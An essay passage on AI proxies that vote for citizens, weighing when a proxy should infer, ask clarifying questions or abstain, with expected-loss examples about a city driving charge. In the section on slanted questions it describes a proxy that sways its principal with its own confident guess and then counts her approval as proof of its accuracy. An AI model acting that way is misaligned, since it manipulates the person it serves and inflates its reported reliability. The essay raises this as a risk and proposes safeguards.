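The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for proxies that ask their principals questions in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. A proxy needn't consult a principal whose past behaviour makes her position clear, but it can otherwise ask her clarifying questions. Schneier and Sanders also suggest that the proxy guess her answer to a real or invented policy question and then check with her. From these checks, the proxy learns how often it needs to consult her, and she learns how far to trust it. People tolerate errors to different degrees, so each principal would decide how often the proxy asks.

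These checks would give an estimate of *p* for the loss model, though slowly. If a proxy guesses right in 34 of 40 checks, its measured accuracy is 85%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 71% and 93%. That range includes 80%, so even 40 checks wouldn't be enough to tell whether the proxy in the worked example should infer or ask.

Schneier and Sanders also worry that people who leave politics to their proxies will lose the habit of forming opinions. They think people develop preferences through education and debate, rather than simply having them already for an AI to discover. If they are right, answering a question can benefit the principal even when the proxy already knows the answer, and this benefit offsets some of the time it takes.

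### Choosing a useful question

A question is worth asking only if some answer could change the vote. Suppose the proxy estimates a 60% chance that the principal would support the city's driving charge. If a question can move this estimate only to 55% or 65%, the proxy will vote yes either way, so asking is no use for this ballot. A better question might move the estimate to 90% or 30%, with equal probability. The expected loss would then fall from 4 to 2, a reduction just equal to the penalty for asking.

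Models are not yet good at finding such questions. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and withheld some of the facts. The models could learn these facts by asking another party specific questions. Some of the facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) notes that models tend to ask generic, safe questions unless rewarded for reducing uncertainty.

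A generic question about the city's measure would be "How important is public transport to you?" The principal takes the bus, so the proxy can guess the answer. "Would you accept a $5 charge if the money could only go to buses?" is much more useful. The Aarau study also supports asking about specifics. Removing people's views on types of project from their profiles reduced the models' accuracy by 18.1%, compared with 3.5% for removing their interest in politics.

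People don't always give the needed information either. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in some sessions. After the model proposed a faulty plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A simulated operator left out that fact in only 7% of replies, so tests with simulated users may make an ask rule look better than it is. But a voting proxy has an easier option than these planning agents because it can ask the principal how she wants to vote, though this takes more of her time if she has to study the measure first.

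### When the question is slanted

The strongest argument against asking is that the question can be slanted too. If the proxy forwards only the ballot title, the principal sees the author's wording directly, and she may be easier to sway than the proxy, which can read the whole measure. Proposition 58, for example, had far more support among voters who saw its official label than among those who read about the repeal it contained.

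If the proxy writes its own question, the developer gains influence instead. The app permissions study, in which Groschupp and colleagues showed users the model's decisions and reasons, suggests how large this influence might be. When users had originally decided differently, they preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. Some had probably overlooked something and were right to change their minds, but others may have deferred to a confident explanation. A proxy that presents its guess and asks for approval could produce the same effect, then count the approval as proof that it had guessed correctly.

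If slanted questions lead the principal to give a wrong answer 5% of the time, the expected loss from asking rises from 2 to 2.5. In the worked example, that increase is enough to eliminate the benefit of the imperfect test.

The proxy can reduce the problem by using the neutral rewrite to ask its question and hiding its own guess until the principal has answered. An organisation with many principals can also randomly split those it asks into two halves and give each half a different fair wording. If 60% say yes to one wording and 45% to the other, the organisation knows that wording affects the answers and can have the proxies explain the difference before they accept a vote.

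### The rules side by side

| Rule | Work shared by all principals | Work for each principal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always infer | None | One model run | Votes that follow the ballot's wording |
| Test, then ask or abstain | Writing and checking variants | Many runs, and an answer to some questions | False alarms, and errors that appear in every version |
| Rewrite, then infer | Writing and checking one neutral text | One run | A mistake in the text that affects everyone |
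| Ask when unsure | None, unless the question uses a rewrite | An answer to some questions | Slanted questions, late replies and fatigue |
| Abstain when unsure | None | One run | Leaving out people the proxy knows little about |

Rewriting suits organisations with many principals and few ballots, because each carefully checked rewrite can serve many people. For one person with a personal agent, a careful rewrite may take more effort than asking a short question. Abstaining works best as a fallback, since it helps only when the agent's guess about the principal's vote is poor and the principal can't be reached.

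### A combined procedure

An organisation can combine the rules so that the expensive steps apply only to ballots that need them:

1. Rewrite the ballot once in neutral wording and check it against the measure.
2. Write one version that favours each side, and run a random sample of proxies on all three texts.
3. If votes in the sample hardly change, have every proxy estimate its principal's vote from the neutral text. If they do change, run every proxy on all three texts.
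4. Adjust each estimate for how accurate similar estimates have been for that principal, and lower it if her proxy's vote changes between texts.
5. Compare (1 − *p*)*L* with the costs of asking and abstaining.
6. If asking is cheapest, choose a question whose answer could change the vote.
7. If no reply comes before the deadline, infer or abstain, whichever has the lower expected loss.
8. Afterwards, ask about a small random sample of inferred votes and use the answers to update *p*.

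For the city's measure, the principal's proxy might estimate a 66% chance that she would vote yes based on the neutral text, 74% based on the supporters' version and 47% based on the opponents' version, so its vote would depend on the wording. Suppose it has been right about 60% of the time in similar cases. The expected loss from inferring her vote is then 4, so it asks whether she would accept the charge if the money could only go to buses. If she says yes and the new estimate is above 80%, it votes yes. If she doesn't reply, it abstains, because the expected loss from abstaining is only 3.

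For a principal who has opposed six new taxes in a row, the proxy might produce estimates of 8%, 11% and 5% on the same three texts. If it has been right about 90% of the time in such cases, it votes no without asking her, with an expected loss of 1.
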